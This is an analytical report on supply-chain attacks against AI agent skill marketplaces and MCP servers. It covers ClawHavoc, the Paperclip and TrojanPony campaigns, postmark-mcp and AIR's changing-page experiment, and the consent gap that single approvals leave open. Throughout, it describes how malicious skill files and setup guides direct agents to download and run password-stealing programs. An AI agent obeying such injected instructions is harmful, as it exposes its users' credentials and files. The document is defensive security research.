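The first large campaign against a skill marketplace began within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular. *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy, dates the first malicious skill on ClawHub to 27 January 2026 and the start of mass uploads to 31 January. Koi disclosed the campaign and named it ClawHavoc on 1 February. According to Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, ClawHub accepted uploads from anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old and added automated scanning only after the February reports.

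Most of the skills tricked users into installing malware themselves. Their documentation looked professional, and in Antiy's samples it ran to 500–700 lines and was probably machine-written. A prerequisites section listed a helper program that the user supposedly had to install before the skill would work. On Macs, this program was Atomic Stealer, which is sold commercially and steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro, another security company, found that the agent could read the false requirement in SKILL.md and present it to the user. A fake dialogue box then asked for the user's password.

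Koi's list suggests that typosquatting was a minor part of the ClawHavoc campaign, although Li and colleagues use ClawHavoc as their main example of it. Only 28 of the 335 skills that Koi attributes to the campaign imitated ClawHub's name. Most of the others were presented as tools people search for, such as wallet trackers or YouTube summarisers, and had names ending in a random string. The random endings probably let one uploader publish many near-identical skills and fill the search results.

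Published counts of malicious skills range from 341 to 1,184. The Chinese blockchain-security company SlowMist counted 472, which Coinlive and Crowdfund Insider's *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub’s AI Plugin Ecosystem* both report. OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* gives a separate early count. The numbers differ because the companies counted different things at different times.

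| Who counted | Date | Malicious skills | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | About 1 February | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub; 335 belonged to one campaign |
| OpenSourceMalware | Uploads from 27 January to 2 February | 28, then 386 | Skills by date of publication, in two waves |
| SlowMist | After Koi's first count | 472 | Skills covered by an alert to SlowMist's clients |
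| Antiy | 5 February | 1,184 | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository, including removed ones |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 | Skills found by continued scanning as ClawHub grew past 10,700 |

Some of the increase from 341 to 472 is due to later counting, since SlowMist's alert already cites the lower figure. SlowMist's number also describes what its warning system covers, so there is no total to compare it with. Later counting cannot explain why Antiy had 1,184 on 5 February and Koi only 824 eleven days later. Antiy searched the marketplace's history, so its count includes packages that ClawHub had already removed. It also counted packages, some of which may be repeated uploads of much the same skill. Twelve accounts uploaded the 1,184 packages, and two of those accounts uploaded 1,067 of them.

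The lists overlap heavily, so adding their counts would overstate the total. Koi, OpenSourceMalware and Crowdfund Insider's summary of SlowMist all name the same server as a source of the malware, which is good evidence that the three companies were examining one operation. All of these companies except possibly OpenSourceMalware sell security products, and Koi used its report to introduce a scanning tool. Still, the technical details shared across the reports make the campaign itself hard to doubt.

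The attackers uploaded their own skills rather than breaking into existing ones, although Li and colleagues write that the campaign "compromised" at least 1,184 skills. None of the counts measure the number of victims. The closest figure is Antiy's total of 14,285 downloads for one uploader's 60 packages, which remained available after the main clean-up.

### The Paperclip campaign and its 1.7 million installations

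The campaign that Zenity Labs uncovered in the summer of 2026 combined several of these routes. On 2 July, the attacker created the look-alike organisation and copied Paperclip's entire source code into it. The copied skills had appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, when their files were still clean. On 11 July, the attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skills, which ranked eighth on the registry's trending list that day.

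The main instruction files still described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed installing or starting. Once a person had chosen the skill, the guide made the agent download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The guide also described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and included a warning to the agent not to use the genuine package.

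The same attacker placed two malicious packages on PyPI in July. Other researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, but the skills kept trending for three weeks. Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August while scanning a large batch of skills for a conference talk. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

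By then skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installations. Li and colleagues repeat the figure without qualification, but Zenity Labs stresses that it does not count unique users and that the number of victims is unknown. One person who installs a skill on three machines, or an automated system that installs it again for every job, can raise the count several times.

The total also adds together the installation counts of six related skills from one repository. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installations and all six together showed 46,600, almost six times as many. The counts evidently rose together, which would happen if most users or automated systems installed the whole set at once. By early August, each skill showed nearly 300,000. The number of separate installations may therefore be closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million, and the number of people may be lower still.

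Installing a skill did not always infect the machine. The malicious program ran only if the agent followed the setup guide or used the attacker's version of the software, and an agent coordinating tasks on a copy of Paperclip that was already running did not need to open the guide. Zenity Labs advises treating a machine as compromised if the program ran, and otherwise treating installation as an exposure that needs checking. The 1.7 million figure is better evidence that skills.sh made the skills highly visible than that they caused great damage.

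### Copies that survive a takedown

Removing a skill's listing from a website stops new users from installing it there but does not affect existing installations. Installing a skill copies a folder of ordinary files to the user's machine. The agent then reads that copy, and the skill format has no mechanism for recalling it. OpenAI, by contrast, could end the use of every ChatGPT plug-in at once, because users reached them only through ChatGPT.

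Public copies can also remain after the original is deleted. Zenity Labs warned that the Paperclip instructions might remain in other repositories and on aggregators, sites that gather listings from elsewhere. Island found more than 600 listings for FakeGit's repositories on public registries such as LobeHub and Glama. Some registries had copied the attackers' documentation in full, including the malicious download link, so deleting the repository's description on GitHub would not have removed the text from those sites.

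Zenity Labs' report shows that the Paperclip attacker placed an identical setup guide in seven folders of a single repository. Removing that repository removed all seven copies. Li and colleagues describe the folders as seven separate locations and cite them in support of their post-takedown replication scenario (T1.5), saying that removing one left the others reachable. The scenario is sound, but it depends on copies outside the attacker's repository.

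TrojanPony provides firmer evidence. Between 26 July and 1 August 2026, a single GitHub account published altered versions of popular skills for Claude Code, with a hidden Windows program that installs a password-stealing trojan. The account copied nine skills, according to Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe*, which summarises AIR's investigation. Five of the fakes reached GitHub's trending list with 2,482 stars in total, most of which AIR believes the attacker bought. The account has since disappeared, but on 26 November AIR still found 413 forks (one-click copies made by other GitHub accounts) of its repositories online.

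AIR's headline figure of 487 malicious repositories covers more than skills. The breakdown in Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir* accounts for all of them:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Surviving forks of the fake skills | 413 |
| Automated forks of a fake PC version of the game GTA VI | 50 |
| Genuine repositories altered with the stolen token | 20 |
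| Fake AI desktop applications | 3 |
| The fake game itself | 1 |
| Total | 487 |

The 413 forks are copies of a handful of fakes. Three fakes, ponytail-improved, ratchet and humanizer-cli, account for 277 of the forks, according to Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026). A fork doesn't prove an infection. Some may belong to developers who saved a skill without running it, and others to automated accounts like the 50 that copied the fake game within seven minutes. But each public fork is another place someone could install the malware from, under an account with no obvious link to the attacker.

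One of the fakes was still listed on skills.sh on 29 November, three days after AIR's report and about four months after the attacker published the originals. Its listing showed favourable results from three security scanners. Clearing such a campaign completely would require GitHub to find the forks, each registry to remove its listings, and users to search their machines. If the malware had already run, deleting the skill's folder would not be enough, because TrojanPony installs its trojan elsewhere on the computer and sets it to restart with Windows.

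## What does a single approval grant?

A user who installs a skill agrees, in effect, to a sentence or two about what it does, but the skill then directs an agent that can do far more. Li and colleagues define this consent gap using two sets. The action space *A* contains every action the agent can take, including file operations, network calls and starting programs. The declared scope *D* contains the actions stated in the skill's description and any named in its optional header fields. The gap is *A* \ *D*, the actions the agent can take that the skill's author has not declared.

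### The gap for the PDF skill

Suppose a user installs pdf-processing, whose description mentions extracting text, filling in forms and merging documents, and then asks for the tables in an annual report. The agent runs on the user's own computer, outside any sandbox. Among many other things, it could take these six actions:

| | Possible action | In the description? | In the body of SKILL.md? |
|---|---|---|---|
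| *a*₁ | Read the annual report | Yes | Yes |
| *a*₂ | Run extract.py and save the tables | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| *a*₃ | Open other PDFs in the same folder, such as payslips | No | Yes |
| *a*₄ | Read saved passwords elsewhere on the computer | No | No |
| *a*₅ | Send a file to an outside address | No | No |
| *a*₆ | Rewrite the standing instructions that the agent reads in every session | No | No |

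The user expected the first two. If *A* contained only these six actions, *D* would be {*a*₁, *a*₂} and the gap would be {*a*₃, *a*₄, *a*₅, *a*₆}.

Opening the payslips counts as part of the gap even though the example SKILL.md openly allows it, because Li and colleagues leave the body out of *D*. Someone who read the whole file before installing would also expect *a*₃ and have three surprises left. The formal gap therefore overstates the problem for a careful reader, but it is probably about right for most people, since few read past the description.

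The gap covers what a skill's author could make the agent do, even if the author never does. A harmless copy of pdf-processing therefore has the same gap as a malicious one, because both direct the same agent. Cato's GIF skill used the gap to encrypt files.

### Four premises

The case against single-approval persistent trust rests on four premises:

1. The user judges a description, and perhaps the files as they stand that day.
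2. The approval covers more actions than the description mentions.
3. The approval lasts across sessions.
4. The approval follows the skill's name or source, whatever its files later contain.

If all four hold, a single approval can authorise an action the user never considered, carried out months after installation through instructions the user never saw. The first two are enough to create a gap between what the user considered and what they authorised on the day of installation, and the others let it widen.

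Users judge little more than a skill's description, partly because the format requires little else from the author. How much they see before installing depends on the marketplace and the runtime. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, describes installation as copying a folder to where the agent looks for skills. The user is not asked for any further approval, so in such cases copying the folder is the approval.

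The second premise needs careful wording. Li and colleagues write that installation grants a skill the full action space, which suggests that the agent gains new powers. Pandey and colleagues write, more exactly, that installation gives the skill authority to direct the agent, but no privilege that the session lacked. The agent could already read the saved passwords, and now a stranger can direct it to do so through the skill's text. Computer scientists call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone else gets it to misuse its legitimate access.

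Pandey and colleagues also estimated how much of this access skills could use. They found evidence of shell execution (running commands directly on the computer) in half of the skills they sampled, file reading in 35%, file writing and network access in 31% each, and access to credentials in 13%. A language model inferred these capabilities from each skill's files, using an unreleased rubric. The sample leaves out the most popular skills and rarely installed ones, so the percentages do not describe the marketplaces as a whole. Shell execution matters most for the consent gap because a single shell command can read files, change them and contact the network.

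The specification determines only part of the second premise. It does not require a runtime to confine a skill to its declared scope, but the size of *A* depends on the runtime and how the user configures it.

The last two premises depend only on the runtime, because the specification has no rule on approval. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" when Anthropic released it. The third premise holds for Claude Code, where a skill in the user's personal folder is available in every project on that machine and a new session does not require a new approval. But the Agent Skills guide for developers who add skills to a runtime mentions the option of asking for the user's consent when the agent activates a skill. The third premise would be false for a runtime that asked every time.

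According to TanStack's documentation for Intent, its tool for finding skills inside software packages, a user can allow a whole package or a single named skill. Allowing a package also admits any skills added to it later. Allowing a single skill does not lock its instructions, which can change when the package updates, and Intent does not yet notify anyone of the change. Claude Code similarly picks up edits to a local SKILL.md file during a running session, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*.

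### Do skills have operator-level authority?

Li and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the specification places an active skill "at operator level". The operator is whoever sets up the agent, such as a company that offers it to customers, and the operator's instructions normally go into the system prompt. According to Li and colleagues, later user input is not meant to override the authority of these instructions. If skills had the same authority, an agent might follow a stranger's skill over its user's objections.

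The specification contains no such rule. It sets out which parts of a skill load and when, but it does not rank a skill's instructions against the user's. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code for this claim. The Agent Skills guide for developers does not support the claim either. It lets developers put the list of skill names and descriptions in the system prompt or in a tool's description. The agent can open SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool, in which case the body reaches the model as a tool result, just as the text of an invoice can.

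Nesbitt, in an essay comparing skill registries with older package managers, writes that a skill's body joins the system prompt on activation. Given the guide, this can be true of only some runtimes. The guide does favour skill instructions in another way, by advising developers to keep them in context when the runtime shortens a long conversation. It also suggests marking them with tags so that the model can tell them apart from other content. A model may well give such text more weight than a paragraph from an invoice, but how much more depends on the model and the runtime, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

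Anthropic's Claude Code also does not seem to treat skill descriptions as trusted text from an operator. When it downloads skills from a user's claude.ai account, it strips control characters from their descriptions and neutralises angle brackets so that a description cannot imitate Claude Code's internal formatting.

Influence over the model is different from permission to act. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Prompt instructions affect what Claude attempts but not what Claude Code allows, so even an instruction in the system prompt cannot unlock a tool that a rule blocks. The claim of operator-level authority is therefore too strong as a description of the specification, but it is a reasonable warning about runtimes that put extension authors' text in the system prompt and place few limits on actions.

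### What allowed-tools allows

Nesbitt describes the optional header field allowed-tools as a pre-approval that removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools. Pandey and colleagues describe it the same way and add that every other tool remains callable. Claude Ninja's *Allowed Tools*, an unofficial tutorial, instead presents the field as a safety limit and tells readers that the skill can then perform only the actions they have authorised. Li and colleagues similarly treat it as a restriction in their scenario of unenforced declaration (T2.3), where some runtimes ignore it.

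The official texts support the pre-approval reading. The summary table in the Agent Skills specification uses the phrase "pre-approved tools the skill may use", which is loose enough to explain the confusion. The field's own entry defines the list as "tools that are pre-approved to run". Anthropic's definition for Claude Code is clearer still: "Tools Claude can use without asking permission during the turn that invokes this skill." Claude Code has a separate field, disallowed-tools, for removing tools.

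If the author of pdf-processing lists only Read, the tool for opening files, the agent in Claude Code can open files without asking until the user sends the next message. It can still run extract.py under the usual permission rules. If the author also lists the shell tool without restrictions, the agent can run shell commands without asking for the rest of the turn. The author can therefore reduce the number of prompts by listing more tools, even though the prompts are supposed to guard against the author. The pre-approval ends with the turn but applies again the next time the skill is used.

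Claude with Skills' *Lesson 03*, another unofficial tutorial, justifies the missing prompts by arguing that the user consented by invoking the skill. This is fair when the user types the skill's name, but not when the model selects the skill itself, which Claude Code permits by default.

The scenario of unenforced declaration therefore needs correcting. A company that moves a skill from Claude Code to the Agent SDK, which ignores the field, loses a set of pre-approvals but no restriction, because the field never restricted the skill in Claude Code. The host application's own rules then apply, and they may be stricter or looser than before. Mistaking the field for a restriction can still create false confidence in any runtime.

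The pre-approval reading also creates a problem for the formal definition of the gap, *A* \ *D*, because *D* includes whatever the optional fields name. An author could list every tool in allowed-tools, and the gap would then be empty even though the user would see the fewest prompts. The definition works better if *D* excludes allowed-tools.

Few authors use the field. Pandey and colleagues found that 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers, about 13%, listed any tools. They judged that 59% of these lists understated what the skill could do (88% on ClawHub and 31% on the other marketplace, skillsmp). These figures are good evidence that a reviewer cannot use the field as an inventory of capabilities, but weak evidence that authors mislead anyone. An author who wants the user to confirm each shell command should leave the shell off the list, and Pandey and colleagues would count that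 omission as an understatement.

### Installation, project trust and single actions

A user may face three separate decisions. Installing a skill adds it to the agent. Trusting a project folder can let in whatever skills it contains. Approving a single action lets the agent make a particular tool call. Claude Code, OpenClaw and TanStack Intent handle these decisions differently. Intent controls which skills an agent can find and is not a full runtime.

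| | Installing a skill | Skills in a project folder | Single actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The user copies the folder or enables the skill in a claude.ai account | Project skill folders that act as plug-ins, with their own MCP servers and automatic commands, load only after the user accepts a trust dialog | Permission rules apply; allowed-tools removes prompts for one turn |
| OpenClaw | The official guidance tells users to read third-party skills before enabling them | Project skills override installed ones | Full access to the computer in the user's main session; the sandbox is optional |
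| TanStack Intent | The user can list the packages and skills to allow, but need not | Skills from the project's own workspace need separate entries on that list | Intent leaves these to the agent |

The entries for OpenClaw come from *From SKILL.md to Shell Access in Three Lines of Markdown*, an analysis by the security company Snyk that quotes OpenClaw's documentation. Snyk wrote it soon after the ClawHavoc campaign, so the defaults may have changed since. By contrast, GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, asks before every tool call by default and skips the prompt only for tools on a skill's allowed-tools list, according to easingthemes' unofficial guide, *allowed-tools*.

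A project folder can contain skills that the user never chose. Someone who downloads a repository of annual reports, for example, may also receive a pdf-processing skill. Nesbitt writes that the dialog asking whether to trust the project is usually the only check on such skills, and that users click through it reflexively. The guide for developers only advises them to "consider" a trust check before loading skills from a project. In Claude Code, skills in subfolders do not load or appear in the menu until the agent first reads or edits a file there, so a user who checks the menu on opening the project may miss some of its skills.

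If the user already has a personal skill called pdf-processing, the runtime determines whether the project's version replaces it. The guide calls it a universal convention that the project's version takes precedence, and OpenClaw follows this order, but Claude Code uses the personal version. Even if the user had checked their personal skill, the same repository could therefore replace it in OpenClaw but not in Claude Code.

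A trust dialog also protects the user only if nothing runs before it appears. Li and colleagues cite a finding by security researchers at Check Point that a malicious repository could make Claude Code run shell commands before showing any trust dialog. The flaw, which Anthropic has since fixed, lay in how Claude Code handled a project's settings files, so it is weak evidence about the skill format.

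### Prompts and sandboxes after installation

The main objection to the argument from the consent gap is that installation is only the first check. If the runtime asks again before a risky command, the skill cannot use the whole of *A* on the strength of the installation alone. The objection is sound, and the definition by Li and colleagues does not account for it. Let *C* be the set of actions that the runtime asks the user to confirm at the time. The actions that the author never declared and the user never separately confirms are then

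*A* \ (*D* ∪ *C*)

For the PDF skill in OpenClaw's main session, with the full access that Snyk describes, *C* is empty and all four actions in the gap remain. In Copilot CLI, *C* includes every tool call by default, so none of the four remains if the agent attempts each one as a separate call. A sandbox changes *A* itself. If the sandbox blocks network access, the agent cannot send a file to an outside address, although it could still open the payslips if they were inside the sandbox. One approval therefore does not grant the whole action space in every runtime.

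Bundled scripts weaken the objection. Running extract.py is a single tool call. Once the user confirms it, the script can read the saved passwords and send them out without further tool calls, so the runtime doesn't prompt the user again. The prompt showed the user the command but not the harmful actions inside the script. In that case, Copilot CLI's default offers much less protection than the formula suggests. Pandey and colleagues make the related point that even accurate declarations cannot limit what a script does. Running the script inside a sandbox can limit it.

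Earlier approvals can also make *C* smaller. Nesbitt points out that if the user has already approved shell commands, file editing and network access for the session, every skill inherits all three. Claude Code's setup check offers to make "auto mode" the default, in which a classifier reviews actions and the user sees fewer prompts. The classifier may stop some harmful actions, but the user still isn't told what the skill is doing. The guide for developers recommends exempting skill folders from file-access prompts, since otherwise each bundled reference file would trigger one. That exemption is modest because it covers only reading the skill's own files.

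A SKILL.md file written for Claude Code can include a shell command. The runtime runs the command and inserts its output into the instructions before the model receives them. A legitimate use is to supply a list of recent changes to a project. On the user's own machine, Claude Code does not run such commands in skills it downloads from a claude.ai account. It does run them in skills stored in the user's local folders, unless a setting turns this off. Anthropic's reason for the distinction is that a local skill is a file the user wrote on that machine, but a marketplace skill written by a stranger also ends up in a local folder.

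Sandboxing is the stronger protection, but users of Claude Code and OpenClaw have to turn it on themselves and decide how strict to make it, and the format gives them little help. The example SKILL.md tells the agent to download a PDF first if it is on the network, but its description doesn't mention this. If a user relies on the description and blocks network access, that part of the skill will stop working, but leaving access open gives a malicious version of extract.py a way to send the passwords out.

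## What if an approved extension changes?

An extension can change after a user approves it, so the agent may use a version the user never approved. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. In the textbook case, a program checks whether a user may open a file and then opens it. If an attacker swaps the file between the two steps, the program opens something it never checked. The attacker has only a fraction of a second to do this, but the interval between approving an agent extension and using it can last for months, which lets an attacker wait until many people have installed the extension before changing it.

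Suppose someone reads every file in pdf-processing on Monday, finds nothing wrong and approves the skill. On Friday the agent uses it to extract tables from a report. What happens then depends on the state of the extension on Friday, which can have five parts:

*x*(*t*) = (*F*, *P*, *C*, *I*, *T*)

An extension's behaviour depends on its own files, the software packages its scripts need, any code it downloads while running, any instructions it retrieves, and any tools it uses on a remote MCP server. Monday's approval is certain to fit Friday's behaviour only if all five are unchanged, and the user checked the extension's own files and probably little else. The consent gap exists even if nothing changes, but a change in any of the five parts also makes a careful reading out of date.

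### Five kinds of change and four safeguards

Besides reviewing an extension before installation, a user or runtime can use three technical safeguards. A file hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's content, so a changed file has a different hash. A dependency lockfile records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every package a program needs, including the packages those packages need. Network limits restrict which addresses the agent and its scripts can contact.

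The table lists the kinds of change each safeguard would expose or stop from taking effect. It assumes that the runtime compares hashes before every use and enforces the lockfile. The entries are deductions from how the safeguards work, not test results.

| What changes | Initial review | File hash | Dependency lockfile | Network limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The extension's own files | No | Yes | No | No, though they may stop stolen data from leaving |
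| An unpinned package | Shows only that the version is open | No | Yes | Only if they block the package registry |
| Code fetched at runtime | Shows only the address | No | No | Yes, if they block the address |
| Instructions fetched at runtime | Shows only the address | No | No | Yes, if they block the address |
| Tools on a remote MCP server | Shows only that day's tool descriptions | No | No | No, because the agent has to contact the server |

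### The extension's own files

If an approval is tied to a skill's name, whoever later controls the skill inherits that approval (T2.2). Li and colleagues cite Snyk, which found skills that were harmless at first but had a structure that let someone add a malicious payload once enough people had installed them.

The new version still has to reach the user's local copy, for example when the extension updates automatically, the user reinstalls it or a shared project syncs. According to Zenity Labs, one of the look-alike skills in the Paperclip campaign already showed 2,264 installations on 5 July, six days before the attacker altered the setup guide. Those copies stayed harmless until something updated them, so the installation count doesn't measure how many copies received the harmful version.

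The clean period also helped the attacker because later visitors to skills.sh saw popularity that the skills had begun to gather while they were harmless. Zenity Labs calls this "marketplace TOCTOU", since new users installed the skills in a different state from the one that had earned the reputation.

A hash of the skill files would have revealed the change made to them on 11 July, but not the malicious code the attacker put into the copied Paperclip program in the same repository on 6 July. The skill files stayed clean between those dates, so their hashes would still have matched, while anyone running the attacker's copy of the program could trigger the malicious code.

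Some marketplaces use a stricter arrangement for coding agents' plug-ins, which can bundle skills with other add-ons. They review a plug-in at one commit, a saved state of its repository identified by a hash, and pin the plug-in to that commit, so the agent should install exactly what they reviewed. *Plugin4Shell*, which the security company AIR published on 17 September 2026, describes how this safeguard failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit but did not verify that they had received it, so someone who controlled the repository could supply different code without any action by the user.

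AIR says that marketplaces cannot fully fix the flaw and that users must update their agents. The company sells a managed marketplace and says in the same post that its customers were not affected, so confirmation from the makers of the four agents would carry more weight. Regardless of AIR's account, a recorded hash protects users only if the software compares it with the files that arrive.

### Cursor: an approval tied to a name

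The code editor Cursor, which has a built-in agent, had a similar weakness in its handling of MCP servers. A project can include a configuration file that lists the servers it uses. Each entry has a name, a command to run on the programmer's computer and, optionally, arguments for that command. Cursor asked for approval the first time it encountered an entry, but it tied that approval only to the entry's name, as Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) explain in *CVE-2025-54136*, a Check Point report.

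Someone with write access to a shared project could therefore add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command under the same name. Cursor ran the new command without asking and did so again whenever the colleague opened the project. In a test, the researchers used this method to gain lasting access to a machine.

Cursor confirmed the flaw in its own advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), so the case is better established than most findings by security vendors. According to the public record of the flaw, available as CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-54136*, an attacker needed either permission to change a branch (a working version of the project) that the victim was using and that contained an approved server, or the ability to write files on the victim's computer.

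Check Point reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not specifically mention the flaw, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. They found that Cursor now asks for approval after any change to an MCP configuration, even an added space. Approval therefore depends on the entry's content as well as its name. Because any change triggers a prompt, Cursor does not have to judge which edits are dangerous, but users also see prompts for harmless edits and some may learn to click through them.

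The fix covers the configuration entry but not the program it starts. An entry may name a package and request the latest release. If the publisher then releases a harmful version, the entry stays the same, so Cursor has no configuration change to show the user.

### Packages without a fixed version

Most scripts rely on packages written by other people. A script's author can pin a package, which means specifying the exact version to use. If a package isn't pinned, the computer normally downloads the latest version, so the script's behaviour can change even if nobody edits the script. Li and colleagues call this a deferred dependency (T4.2).

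The security company SafeDep demonstrated the problem in January 2026 with a skill that formats code. SafeDep's *Agent Skills Threat Model* describes a harmless Python script that lists one package, without a version number, in comments at the top. When the agent runs the script, a standard tool reads the list, downloads the latest version of the package and starts the script, all without notifying the user. A reviewer who checked the skill and the package that day would find nothing malicious, because no malicious code would exist yet. If the package's owner later published a malicious version, the next use of the skill would run it.

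SafeDep showed how a later release would reach the user, though it did not run malicious code. This is enough to support its conclusion that the agent settles at runtime, not at review time, which code it will run. The company also notes that Python's format for listing packages and the tool both allow version numbers, so neither is faulty. The same problem affects ordinary software, but with these skills the computer can look for a newer package each time the agent runs the script, so the user need not update or reinstall anything.

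Pinning by the skill's author protects against someone who takes over an honest author's package, but not against a dishonest author, who can deliberately leave the version open or later pin a harmful one. A runtime that required a lockfile would prevent the author from leaving the version open, and a file hash that covered the lockfile would expose a later change to the pinned version.

PromptArmor, another security company, analysed 1,046,413 skills from leading marketplaces and found that 133,074 of them, about 13%, import an external package. An import is a deferred dependency only if the skill doesn't fix the package's version, so the share of skills exposed this way could be much lower. The count also doesn't measure how many of the packages are malicious.

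### postmark-mcp: a harmful update

A real case from September 2025 followed this pattern. postmark-mcp was an MCP server that let an AI assistant send emails through Postmark, a service that sends emails for other software. SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the package on npm, the JavaScript registry, was a copy of a legitimate GitHub project of the same name. Koi Security found no malicious behaviour in versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15, but version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher's server.

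The publisher released that version on 17 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. The copied emails could include password-reset links and invoices. Neither the sender nor the intended recipient would see the extra address, because mail programs hide blind copies. Someone who reviewed the server in August would have had no reason to distrust it, and a user whose assistant always started the latest release would have received the change automatically.

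A lockfile pinned to version 1.0.15 would have kept the harmful line out. Network limits would probably not have helped, because the server had to contact Postmark to send any email and could pass along the extra address with the genuine ones. Postmark would then have delivered the copy, so the user's machine did not need to contact the attacker's server.

Reports of the damage conflict. ThaiCERT gives 1,643 downloads before the package left npm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* attributes to Koi an estimate of 15,000 users, 20% of them active, across 300 organisations. But 20% of 15,000 is 3,000, and 15,000 is about nine times ThaiCERT's download total. SC Media mentions 1,500 weekly downloads, and 20% of that is 300, so the 15,000 is probably a misprint for 1,500. Nobody counted the victims. The 300 organisations and the accompanying range of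 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day are both estimates that treat each active download as a separate organisation.

The published accounts also have a common origin, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The vulnerability record, Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), credits Koi's researcher Idan Dardikman and describes the change as "reportedly" made. Anyone with copies of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 could still check the claim by comparing them. As with malicious skills, removing the package from npm did not remove it from users' machines.

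### Code fetched at runtime

Code that a skill fetches from an ordinary web address (T4.3) has no release number, unlike a package from a registry, so the owner of the address can replace the code after a review without publishing a new version. Li and colleagues cite Snyk on skills that fetch code this way.

In the Paperclip campaign, the password-stealing program came from the attacker's server, so the attacker could replace it without changing the skill again. Zenity Labs captured the program by letting agents follow the instructions in a test environment, and the server supplied it several times. On 30 July, the attacker changed the download address used by the copied Paperclip software and made its normal installation trigger the download too.

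An author can make such a download safer by including the expected hash in the skill, so that the script rejects any other content. A dishonest author will leave the hash out, but a reviewer can see that it is missing and refuse the skill for that reason, without knowing what the address will serve later. Limiting network access to known addresses would also block many of these downloads, but it fails if the attacker uses a site that the user has allowed for other work, such as GitHub.

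### AIR's experiment with a changing web page

A skill that downloads no code itself can still send the agent to a web page for instructions, and the page can change. In June 2026, AIR, the company that later published Plugin4Shell, tested this on members of the public.

1. **The skill:** AIR wrote brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page for a brand using Stitch, a real Google tool. For the setup, the skill sent the agent to an online guide. The address resembled one for Stitch but belonged to AIR.

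2. **Acceptance:** AIR submitted the skill to a community repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 GitHub stars. The repository accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared under the repository's star count.

3. **Advertising:** AIR promoted the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers. At this stage the address led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried rated the skill safe.

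4. **The change:** After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page. The new version told agents to download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

This account comes from The Hacker News (2026). The skill's files never had to change, so a file hash would have matched throughout. A more careful reading might not have helped either. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the file and found instructions that a competent author might write for any new software tool, including advice to follow the current documentation and to handle the installation without bothering the user. Only the address was wrong, and a reader would have had to know Google's real address to notice.

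Hoppe also traced the submission and its review on GitHub, where the file was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. His work confirms that the repository accepted the skill and shows what the skill contained. The Hacker News adds that the tested scanners examine only the files submitted to them and that other researchers had independently demonstrated the same blind spot. It attributes three claims to AIR, without independent confirmation: the number of affected agents, the presence of corporate accounts among them, and that AIR could have taken full control.

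AIR's wording has also varied. The Hacker News reports that the skill "reached" roughly 26,000 agents, while AIR's Plugin4Shell post says the company "seized control" of more than 26,000. It is more accurate to say that about 26,000 agents ran AIR's harmless code, by the company's own unverified count. "Reached" is too weak because AIR counted agents by the email addresses it received, and an address would arrive only if an agent had followed the new page and run the script, not just installed the skill or opened the page. "Seized control" is too strong because the script only sent one email address and stopped. A criminal could have used the same opening to run something worse, limited by whatever access each agent had.

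### How many skills rely on outside instructions?

AIR also surveyed 142,836 published skills. Li and colleagues report that 17,822 of them (12.5%) referred to untrusted external sources of instructions. These skills accounted for 6.7 million installations.

The survey measures exposure, not attacks. SiliconANGLE describes the sources as unverified, which could include an honest author's own website. PromptArmor used a broader definition and found a much higher figure: 522,456 skills, about half its sample, referred to an external web address. Its count includes addresses that skills send data to as well as those they retrieve something from, so the two results are compatible. Both companies sell security services, and AIR's figure in particular depends on how it defined "untrusted".

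A skill that fetches instructions from an outside source can stay current, whereas a copy of a new programming tool's manual in the skill's folder would soon go out of date. But Anthropic warns in its documentation, as The Hacker News notes, that fetching from external addresses is risky because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill. An author can reduce this risk by including a fixed copy of the instructions, so that the agent acts on text a reviewer could have read, but the author then has to update the copy.

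### Tools on a remote MCP server

postmark-mcp's code ran on the user's machine, so investigators could compare one release with the next. They cannot do this with a remote MCP server, because its operator can change it at any time without changing any file on the user's machine. Li and colleagues cite Hou and colleagues, who call this a "rug pull", in which a tool gains the user's trust and later turns harmful.

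Two parts of such a tool can change. The first is the description that the model reads, to which an operator could add instructions after the user has approved the server. The agent's software receives this description, so it could store a hash of the approved version and ask the user to approve it again if the text changes. Cursor's fix would not do this by itself, because it compares the local configuration, which might contain only the server's address.

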